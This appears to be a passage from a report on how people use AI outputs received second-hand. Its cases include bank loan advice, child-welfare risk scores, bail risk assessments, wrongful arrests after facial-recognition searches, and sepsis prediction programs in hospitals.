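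*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank that used real advice and real money. Twenty-seven bankers first received an AI's estimates of how likely various borrowers were to default, then made their own recommendations on whether to invest in the loans. They departed from the AI's recommendation in 30% of cases, but their advice was not significantly more or less accurate than the AI's.

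The researchers then approached customers in two branches. For each of ten loans, they gave customers 100 euros to invest or keep, and customers had a chance of receiving the actual payoff from one decision. Customers decided, received advice and decided again. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI and had the final say. A third group got the same advice as the second but believed that it came from a banker alone.

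On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave the same advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when the AI advised alone. Yang and colleagues estimated that a banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 15.5 percentage points across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences between customers and in the advice.

The bankers had not made the advice more accurate, so accuracy cannot explain the customers' response. Yang and colleagues concluded from a follow-up online experiment that the main reason was emotional trust in a human adviser. The extra trust earned the customers money because seven of the ten recommendations were right, but it would have lost them money if the advice had been worse.

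Customers who knew that the banker had used an AI followed the advice about as much as those who did not know, with no significant difference between them. With just over forty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also told customers who knew about the AI how accurate it was, but gave no such figure for the banker alone.

Disclosing AI involvement did matter in two studies of medical advice with 2,280 participants. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* gave everyone the same information but attributed it to an AI, a doctor or a doctor with an AI. Participants thought the advice was less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI, with or without a doctor. According to Zysk and colleagues' summary, they were also less willing to follow it, and adding a doctor to the AI made no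 significant difference.

This seems to contradict the bank experiment. The results may differ because the medical participants were judging a scenario, while the bank customers were investing money, and Maier and colleagues' results show how far ratings and behaviour can diverge. People may also want different things from a doctor and a banker.

The wording of advice matters as well as its source. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 people rated financial advice that varied in style and stated source. The style mainly affected how they judged the message, the stated source mainly affected how expert they thought the source was, and neither effect depended on the other. A system user who rewrites an AI output may therefore change how persuasive it is, even if they say where it came from. These were also ratings, so they do not show what anyone would have done.

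All these experiments varied the apparent source of the advice, but none removed information during the handover, as the analyst did when he reduced twenty faces to one. The bank's customers, for example, saw the same seven facts about each loan as the bankers and the AI did. So there is some evidence that a colleague's name makes AI advice more persuasive, but these experiments do not show how well people catch errors when they see only part of an output.

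### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence from real decisions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that the county's hotlines for suspected child abuse and neglect record 15,000 calls each year. A call screener decides whether an investigator should visit the family. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. The screener sees the tool's score, from 1 to 20, but the investigator does not.

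If the predicted risk of placement is 18 or higher, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the screener can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

For some time after the launch, a technical fault fed wrong values into the calculation, so screeners sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The fault offered a rare chance to study how screeners respond to wrong scores, because it would be unethical to show them wrong scores on purpose.

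The screeners responded to the tool. They sent about 45% of cases for investigation both before and after its launch, but the mix of cases changed. Among cases that should have been marked mandatory, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%.

However, they did not follow the scores blindly. They sent 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators who visited families in this range opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators had not seen the score, so they were not just agreeing with it.

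The screeners could have produced this pattern without noticing anything wrong with a score. A screener who gave most weight to the caller's account and the family's records would have made many of the same decisions. Some of the wrongly marked families may also have needed a visit for other reasons, so 57% is not an error rate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still consult the call and the county's records, which contained the right information even when the score did not. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not vary either condition to test them. If they are right, the result is not very reassuring about output users in general, because someone who hears only that "the family scored 19" has neither the call nor the records to check it against.

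### Keeping the score from the person who acts

The people who run a model may deliberately withhold its scores from the people who act on its output. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County in which a model scored about 27,000 people who had been booked into jail in the previous three years. Each month a crisis team received the names of 100 people to contact. The researchers did not tell the team anyone's risk tier or rank, so that everyone on the list would get the same attention. This also meant that the team could not notice a score that looked wrong.

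*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) examines this arrangement more closely in a larger Colorado trial, which covered 4,681 children reported to one county's child protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The trial randomly assigned whether the team could see a child's score from a tool similar to Allegheny's. The investigators who visited the families did not receive the score.

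Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often, so by the usual measures they barely followed it. But children whose teams had the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068), and a combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The size of the benefit is uncertain because both results are close to the conventional threshold of 0.05 and Grimon and Mills had not specified the combined index in advance.

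The investigators' findings support the same conclusion. They found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Knowing the scores might have made the investigators look harder at high-scoring children. They did not know them, so their visits were a more independent check on the team's choices than the detective's second look at the same two photographs. Investigators could in theory have read the scores in the team's notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of no case where an investigator did.

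The score seems to have helped by changing what the teams discussed. When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. The trial is a reason to be careful with measures of how closely people follow an output, because an output can improve decisions without people doing what it recommends.

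It does not show what would happen if investigators had the score. They might rely on it too much, or use it to ask better questions. To find out, researchers would need to show the score to some investigators and not others.

### A judge and a risk score in Dane County

In a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge was an output user who received a score that other people had prepared. Soon after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or require cash bail. The PSA uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns these estimates into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

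*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that every case received a PSA over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, but the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases. The following percentages are calculated from counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
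| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge's decisions agreed with the PSA about three times in four when the judge saw it and 70% of the time when the judge did not, so seeing it raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points. The right-hand column alone would therefore overstate the PSA's influence. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, because the PSA made it more common in some cases and less common in others.

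Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but according to the counts, 70% is how often judges' decisions matched the PSA in cases where they did not receive it.

Finding out whether the PSA improved decisions is harder because, when a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation can get around this problem, as an example with invented numbers shows.

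Suppose 200 arrested people are randomly assigned to two groups of 100, and the judge sees the PSA for only one group. About the same number in each group would return to court if released on a signature bond. Without the PSA, the judge releases 70 people on signature bonds, of whom 55 return and 15 do not. With it, the judge also releases 70, of whom 58 return and 12 do not. That is three fewer mistaken releases. Because three more people who would return are released, three fewer face cash bail unnecessarily. The judge therefore makes six fewer mistakes with the PSA, although the total number of mistakes in each group is unknown.

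In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also calculated that always following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge made. The PSA tended to recommend cash bail for people who would not have offended. The judge therefore had good reason not to follow it more closely.

An average can hide effects on particular groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But it found some signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

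The trial measured the effect of giving an output user a score. It does not show the effect of distance, because the judge never operated the PSA and never heard a colleague's summary of it. The judge received the scores and the recommendation directly, so this handover probably lost much less information than a telephone call or a two-word email would. Grimon and Mills point out that the published evaluation covered only one judge. Another judge might respond differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how biases in judges' responses could affect the trial's estimates.

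A newer trial of the PSA in four Utah counties records more of the information available to the output user. According to *Triage Score* (2026), judges decided online using the charges, a police statement giving the grounds for the arrest, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in randomly selected cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained the same materials, so they could compare each decision with everything the judge had seen. The criminal history partly overlaps with the PSA's inputs, while the police statement can contain new information. Researchers could use these files to study which kinds of information lead judges to depart from the PSA, although here too the judges receive the PSA itself and not a colleague's account of it.

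## What has happened when one police unit runs the search and another makes the arrest?

The judge in the Dane County trial received the risk score itself, but a detective who asks another unit to run a face search may receive only a name and a percentage. Several American police forces have arrested the wrong person after such a search. Most public information about these cases comes from lawsuits and from police statements made after the case failed. We can learn from them how a handover can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

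### From the photograph to the arrest

A search starts with a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person, often taken from a security camera. An analyst loads it into the program, which finds the face, converts it into a numerical code called a template and compares it with templates of the photographs in a database. The program returns a list of candidates with similarity scores. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) of Robert Dillon, a Florida man suing over his arrest, points out that a list can contain hundreds of faces, and that the right one may be far down the list or missing.

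The analyst decides whether any candidate is worth reporting and, if so, hands the name over to the investigator. The investigator should then look for other evidence, such as phone records or an alibi, and she may show the candidate's photograph to a witness. If she thinks she has enough, she applies for a warrant, usually through a prosecutor, and a judge decides whether the evidence amounts to probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest. Another officer may then make the arrest hundreds of miles away. Of all these people, probably only the analyst has seen the list of candidates.

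A 93% similarity score does not mean a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. FACES, a database run by the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one in five million photographs of strangers would score 93% or higher against a particular blurred picture. FACES would then contain about eight such photographs. If the culprit is also in the database and scores as high, he is one of about nine candidates, but if he is not in it, all eight are wrong. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more lookalikes.

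### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, someone defrauded several banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Security cameras filmed a woman who had used a fake ID. The Fargo police had no face recognition software, but the police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud, used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs copied from the internet. A West Fargo investigator uploaded the photograph from a fake ID, and Clearview returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee.

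West Fargo sent the result to Fargo's detectives. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later said his detectives "assumed wrongly that they had also sent in the surveillance photos", according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* reports that the detectives also assumed the ID was the one the suspect had used in Fargo on 9 May.

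The first assumption mattered because a fraudster can put anybody's picture on a fake ID. The face on the card may have looked like Lipps, as Clearview's match indicated, but that would not show that Lipps had walked into a bank. If West Fargo had searched with the surveillance pictures and got the same name, the result would have been much stronger evidence. The detectives treated the match as if it had come from that stronger search, and they could not have told from the name alone which pictures had been used.

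West Fargo's detectives decided that they lacked the evidence to charge any person of interest in their case. They took no further action against Lipps, but the department that received the output from them sought a warrant. The two departments were investigating different incidents and may have had different evidence, but the second department apparently received Lipps's name without West Fargo's caution.

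*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) gives the police department's timeline. Fargo police sent their investigation to the State's Attorney, the county prosecutor, on 2 June. On 1 July the prosecutor issued charges, and a judge signed the warrant and authorised extradition. Officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July. She did not reach the jail in Fargo until 30 October, and a court set bail at $100,000, which she could not pay.

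Part of the delay may have had other causes. Lipps says in her own lawsuit that Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Fargo police said they could not tell whether she stayed in Tennessee for that reason or because she fought extradition.

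The police say they first learned on 5 December that Lipps was in custody. Her lawyers dispute this and told CNN they had seen a 14 July email informing various North Dakota law enforcement personnel of the arrest. On 12 December her lawyer told the prosecutor about evidence in her favour, including bank records placing her in Tennessee during the crimes. A detective interviewed her a week later, and on 23 December the authorities agreed to drop the charges. She left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest, having lost her home and her car.

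The dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors can bring the charges again. Her lawyer, Dane DeKrey, told Ratanpal that nobody had formally withdrawn the suspicion against her (*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026).

### What the Fargo police did to check

Zibolski told CNN that investigators had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before they sent the case to the prosecutor. Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*, could not establish what other evidence linked Lipps to the fraud. Lipps's lawyers said they had found no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. According to the lawsuit, she also differed from the woman in the surveillance footage in build, facial features and tattoos. If so, the detectives could have made a useful check by comparing Lipps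 with the footage. This would not have repeated the program's comparison, because West Fargo had searched with the ID photograph.

Zibolski also pointed out that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case for probable cause, but both were working from material the detectives had supplied. If the file made it seem that the search had used a picture of the woman in the bank, neither could have noticed the mistake without asking which picture it was.

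By late March 2026 he had admitted that the department made errors. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* quotes him as saying that investigators overlooked steps and that a supervisor might have suggested other steps before the case went to the prosecutor. He apologised for any damage to the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

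He issued a temporary directive on 20 March, and a permanent policy followed five days later. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) treats a search result as an investigative lead only and forbids officers to arrest anyone on that basis alone. It also makes several more specific demands:

- A supervisor must approve each search request in advance.
- Officers should submit all the probe images from an incident, and only to approved state or federal intelligence centres. They may not use another police department's system.
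- The investigator must record which agency did the comparison, how many leads it produced and what else supports the identification. The policy suggests interviews, phone data and bank records.
- Before a case goes to the prosecutor, a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports it.
- The commander of the investigations division audits searches and case outcomes every month.

The rule about submitting all the images directly addresses what went wrong. The last review before a case reaches the prosecutor would also have helped if the supervisor had asked where Lipps was in April and May. But the list of what an investigator must record does not include which image the agency searched or the candidates' scores, so a supervisor could read a complete record and still repeat the detectives' mistake.

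Zibolski justified the ban on West Fargo's system by saying that his department did not know how it was run or overseen. He said senior officers had not known that West Fargo owned it. The detectives evidently knew more than the senior officers did, because West Fargo says it shared the result at Fargo's request.

On 15 September 2026 Lipps sued the city and Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the warrant, for $10 million. She alleges false arrest and malicious prosecution, among other things, and says the department failed to train or supervise its officers. She does not accuse Heck of using the software himself, and West Fargo is not a defendant. According to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026), the city denies her allegations and wants the case dismissed with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing the same claims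 again.

### The Jacksonville arrests

Robert Dillon's case involved three agencies. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen, and the department sent pictures to nearby agencies. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, ran a face search. According to investigating officer Scott O'Connell's notes, Walters replied that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

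This account comes mainly from the *First Amended Complaint* and gives Dillon's side of a case that no court has decided. He alleges that Walters did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or how poor the picture was, and that O'Connell never asked. O'Connell telephoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A search of licence plate readers found neither of his vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The restaurant manager had described the culprit as a regular customer, which someone from Fort Myers was unlikely to be. Dillon says O'Connell left all of this out of the warrant application.

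The sergeant's sentence about a 93% match did reach the judge, word for word. A reader who knows nothing about similarity scores will take 93% as near certainty, even if nobody makes the wording more confident along the way.

The application also reported that the manager had picked Dillon out of six photographs. She wrote that she was completely sure. The way police assemble a photo lineup makes her choice much weaker as independent corroboration. The program had chosen Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage. Police choose the other photographs, known as fillers, because they resemble the suspect, in this case Dillon. Dillon was therefore likely to look more like the culprit than any of the fillers did, whether he was guilty or not. The manager could still have rejected all six, so her choice was some evidence against him, but probably far weaker evidence than if police had found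 him by some other route.

Police have disputed the claim that they relied on face recognition alone. Biometric Update reported that two witnesses picked out Dillon, but his lawsuit describes only the manager's identification and alleges that nobody showed the girl photographs. Even two identifications would have the same weakness if both witnesses saw a lineup built around the program's candidate.

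A Lee County sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. When Dillon protested, the deputy told him, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. Jacksonville Beach police later said the decision to proceed with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for bringing him a face recognition hit as probable cause.

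Jacksonville police arranged the arrest of Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. In April 2025 a man told them he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. Investigators ran surveillance footage through face recognition, and Richardson's wife says an officer told her that her husband came back as an 85% match. The buyer then picked Richardson out of a photo lineup. According to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home and job*, timecards later showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away. Richardson learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about something else. He spent 83 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026.

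The buyer chose the wrong man even though he had met the seller and was therefore a better witness than the restaurant manager, who had been busy with other work. The sheriff's office ran both the search and the investigation, but that didn't prevent the mistake. The two roles can even belong to one person, as in *Osorio v. Kilmer*, where the same detective did the search and made the arrest.

| Person arrested | Who ran the search | Who sought the warrant | Who made the arrest | Time in custody |
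| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angela Lipps | West Fargo police | Fargo police | Officers in Tennessee | 163 days |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Jacksonville Beach police | A Lee County deputy | One night |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Police in Charlotte | 83 days |

All three arresting officers were carrying out another force's warrant. They had little reason to know about the search and could not easily have reopened the investigation during the arrest.

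Reporters described another Jacksonville case in September 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, writes about an innocent 38-year-old man she calls Nick. The sheriff's office investigated him in a sting operation against child sex offenders. He lost $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his daughter. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, found that the deputy responsible was not on a list of unreliable officers.

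### How common wrongful arrests are

Dillon's lawyers counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States as of July 2026. In more than half, a witness viewing a photo lineup had picked the lookalike suggested by the program. The lawyers' list does not name Nick, so the count was probably too low by the autumn. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also put the number at over a dozen.

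Nobody knows what share of searches these cases represent, because no one publishes a national count. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system alone. Fifteen cases in a million searches would be about one in 67,000, which is a poor measure of the risk because most searches lead to no arrest. It would be better to compare the cases with the number of arrests that followed a search, but nobody has counted those arrests.

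The number of known wrongful arrests is also a minimum. Police in Maryland had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but the press did not report it until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. People with good alibis and determined lawyers are more likely to be counted. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail, or who never learns that the police used a face search, will not be.

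### Whether people can catch the software's errors

The arrangement depends on an analyst being able to spot a wrong candidate. David White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with the face recognition system that Australia's passport office used to detect identity fraud. Participants compared an applicant's photograph with a short list of faces that the system had picked from a large database, and decided whether any of them was the same person. Students made errors on more than half of the lists of adults and more than 60% of the lists of children.

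Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than the students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, did about 20 percentage points better. They still made many mistakes, and Dillon's lawyers cite a similar error rate of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated searches. Programs have become far more accurate since 2015, but the analyst's task is not necessarily easier, because a better program searching a larger database will find more convincing lookalikes.

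In 2020 John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin tested how people compare faces when they have already been given an answer. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar the two faces in each pair were. Some volunteers first saw a label stating that a computer or a person had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. Labels naming a computer and labels naming a person had the same effect, although the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task.

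The volunteers changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match, but they did not become worse at telling right pairs from wrong ones. In an invented example, a detective checking an analyst's match without a label accepts 80% of right pairs and 20% of wrong ones. With the same ability but a lower threshold, she might accept 91% of right pairs and 37% of wrong ones. Her approval would then be about 2.5 times as likely for a right pair as for a wrong one, down from four times, so it would add less to what the analyst has already reported.

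The finding suggests that an analyst's identification of a suspect could sway a detective about as much as a computer's. But the volunteers were not detectives, and they had only the faces to consult.

In a 2025 study by Jeff Kukucka and colleagues, participants compared a culprit's face with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates high, medium and low confidence scores. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the culprit, and he was the one they most often misidentified as the culprit. Randomly assigned information suggesting guilt, such as a record of similar crimes, had the same effect. The searches were again simulated, but participants saw information similar to what an investigator receives when a colleague emails her a name, a percentage and a criminal record.

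All three studies are about looking at faces, so they are not evidence against checking a timecard or a bank record, which is what cleared Richardson and Lipps.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition shortens the time between search and action from weeks to seconds. British police set up cameras in a busy place and compare passing faces with a watchlist. When the program finds a likely match, it raises an alert. An operator then compares the pictures, and officers on the street decide whether to stop the person.

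Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* describes research on those officers by the sociologists Pete Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes. In a 2021 paper, they argued that an officer who recognises a wanted man uses his own discretion, while an officer who receives an alert acts on a suggestion from elsewhere. Officers then "act more akin to intermediaries" between the computer and the public. Unlike the intermediaries of the 1970s, these officers are output users, and the alert has influenced their view of the person before they look at the person's face.

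Fussey and Daragh Murray's 2019 evaluation of the Metropolitan Police's London trials gives some idea of how well the human checks worked. They analysed 42 matches from six deployments. Operators rejected 16 and treated 26 as credible. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, but only eight of them were correctly matched to the watchlist. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the operators caught 16 of 30 known errors. Fussey and Murray saw a "presumption to intervene" among the officers, who tended to stop people the system had flagged.

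Storer's *Who governs police AI?* cites the same evaluation for an error rate of 81%, because only eight of the 42 matches proved correct. Later results look very different from those early trials. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned over three million faces and raised about 2,000 alerts, of which the force classed ten as false. Eight of those ten concerned Black people.

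The force expresses this as a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was about 0.5%. That is low enough that following an alert is usually reasonable. But it also means an officer could work for months without seeing a false alert, and so have little practice at handling one.

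The officer has a great advantage over a detective who gets an email, because the person is in front of him and can show identification. This only helps if the officer gives the documents more weight than the alert. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, was on his way home from volunteering when the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly identified him. Officers held him for almost thirty minutes, repeatedly asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents. He later took the force to court over its use of the technology.

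An officer who receives a correct alert must still decide what to do. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argue that an alert alone does not give British police the reasonable suspicion they need to detain someone. They also found that the Metropolitan Police's watchlists included missing people and people at risk of harm, as well as suspects. The officer therefore needs to know why a person is on the list, because some people on it need help and have done nothing wrong.

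### What the police gain

Police forces use face recognition because it gives them names they might not otherwise have, though a possible match does not by itself solve a crime. Storer reports that live facial recognition helped London's police arrest more than 1,300 suspects between January 2024 and September 2025. British forces also run over 25,000 searches a month against custody photographs. The New York Police Department has said its face unit handled 9,850 requests in 2019 and returned 2,510 possible matches, some of them in murder and rape investigations.

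The Fargo investigation offers some support for the technology. When the police finally sent the surveillance pictures to the state intelligence centre, the centre identified other potential suspects.

It is harder to say how many of these cases police would have solved anyway. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of those identifications, and people made the rest. Mike Neville, a former detective who obtained the figures, asks why the force is spending money on technology when staff do 80% of the work. He has an interest in the answer, because he founded the force's unit of "super recognisers" and still trains them. These are officers with an exceptional memory for faces. But more than 2,000 identifications a year is a substantial contribution, unless people would have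 made most of them without the software.

Live deployments also take around 15 officers each, according to Murray. The Metropolitan Police averaged nearly five arrests per deployment in the year to September 2025, or about one for every three officers. The value of those arrests depends on how serious the offences were and whether police would soon have found the same people at home.

Software and super recognisers can also work together. Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury, 26, to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he says he has never visited. Police arrested him at his home in Southampton, 100 miles away. Thames Valley has about 40 trained super recognisers, but according to Neville, nobody asked any of them to look at the pictures before the arrest.

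## Who acts on AI outputs in health care, and how well do they check them?

A doctor who receives an AI output second-hand can check it by examining the patient. Emergency physicians at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina have received outputs this way since November 2018, when the hospital introduced a program called Sepsis Watch. Nurses watch the program's screen and telephone the physicians, who do not see the screen themselves.

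In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built a program to predict sepsis and introduced it at Duke. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. About one in five patients admitted to Duke develop it, and about one in ten of those die in hospital. Early treatment helps, but experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis. Every hour, the program uses a deep-learning model trained on Duke's records to estimate each adult patient's risk of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next few hours.

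Duke's earlier warning system sent pop-ups to front-line staff. It fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. For Sepsis Watch, Duke therefore gave the display to its rapid response nurses, who specialise in patients whose condition is getting worse. Patients appear on an iPad as coloured cards, red for high risk and black for those who already meet the criteria for sepsis. The nurse calls the physician in charge of each patient with a red or black card. The nurse may not diagnose sepsis, and the physician decides whether to treat.

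A card turns red when the risk score passes 60%, but only 20% of the patients above that threshold had sepsis. A physician who heard "a score of over 60%" would probably think sepsis more likely than not, just as a judge might misread a 93% face match. The nurses passed on the risk category rather than the score, and leaving out that detail may have made the handover less misleading in this case.

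### What the nurses added

The designers had expected the nurse to read the card and call the physician. In practice, nurses first read the notes and test results in the patient's full record so they could answer the physician's questions. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), call this "repair work". The program had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, since a nurse elsewhere in the hospital was now prompting a senior physician about a patient the nurse had never seen. The nurses had to find ways of doing this that physicians would accept. Elish and Watkins argue that such work often goes unnoticed and undervalued.

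Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Nurses grouped several patients into one call, avoided calling just before a change of shift, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. One nurse mentioned a test or drug the physician had already ordered, to show that this was not a cold call.

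In these handovers, the nurses passed on more than the program's output, whereas the analyst in the invented police case sent only a two-word email. But much of what the nurses added came from notes the emergency staff had written. One physician was willing to bet that every order for blood cultures would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If so, the model was flagging patients partly because a doctor already suspected infection, and anyone who took the call as a second opinion would be counting the same suspicion twice.

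The physicians trusted the model less than the nurses did. The physicians had seen it miss serious cases and raise false alarms, while the nurses had received figures on the program's success. Several physicians wanted to hear about patients the program had caught and they had missed. Physicians also sometimes asked why a patient was high risk, but the nurses could not answer because the model's output doesn't include reasons.

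Nurses also didn't push back when a physician disagreed. One explained that the physician knew the patient, while she was looking at a computer screen. Deferring is sensible when four in five red cards are false alarms, but it leaves the patient whose alert is correct dependent on the physician's first impression. Some nurses waited for more test results before calling, which made the call better informed but left less warning time.

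Even so, physicians who distrusted an alert told Sandhu and colleagues that they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. All fifteen interviewees had volunteered and four had helped develop the program, so the interviews may make the arrangement look better than it was. Duke later stopped requiring a call when a physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

### Whether patients did better

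Duke first measured success by how often patients received the full "bundle" of tests and treatments that the US government recommends for sepsis. According to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, the rate averaged 28% from 2016 until the autumn of 2018 and 63% over the next two quarters. The predictions may explain little of this increase, because Duke's clinicians thought most failures came from poor follow-up after sepsis had been recognised, and nurses used the same iPad to track whether each treatment had been given.

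Evidence on deaths is weaker. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) presented no data on clinical impact. HIMSS, a health technology association, has since credited Sepsis Watch with a 31% fall in Duke's sepsis mortality. Its article, which promotes its own scheme for rating hospitals' use of electronic records, does not explain how the figure was calculated. If a hospital starts to recognise milder cases, its sepsis death rate will fall even if it prevents no deaths.

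There is better evidence for a similar arrangement in San Diego, where a program called COMPOSER alerts the nurse, who decides whether to tell a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments before and after the program's launch. After the launch, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the program. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible, because the five months after the launch included most of a winter. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

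Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month and promised to notify a doctor immediately in about 55% of cases. Patients in those cases got antibiotics sooner. For one typical patient, Boussina and colleagues estimated a wait for antibiotics of 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The nurses probably notified doctors about the patients who looked most ill, whom doctors would have treated faster anyway. Nobody measured whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

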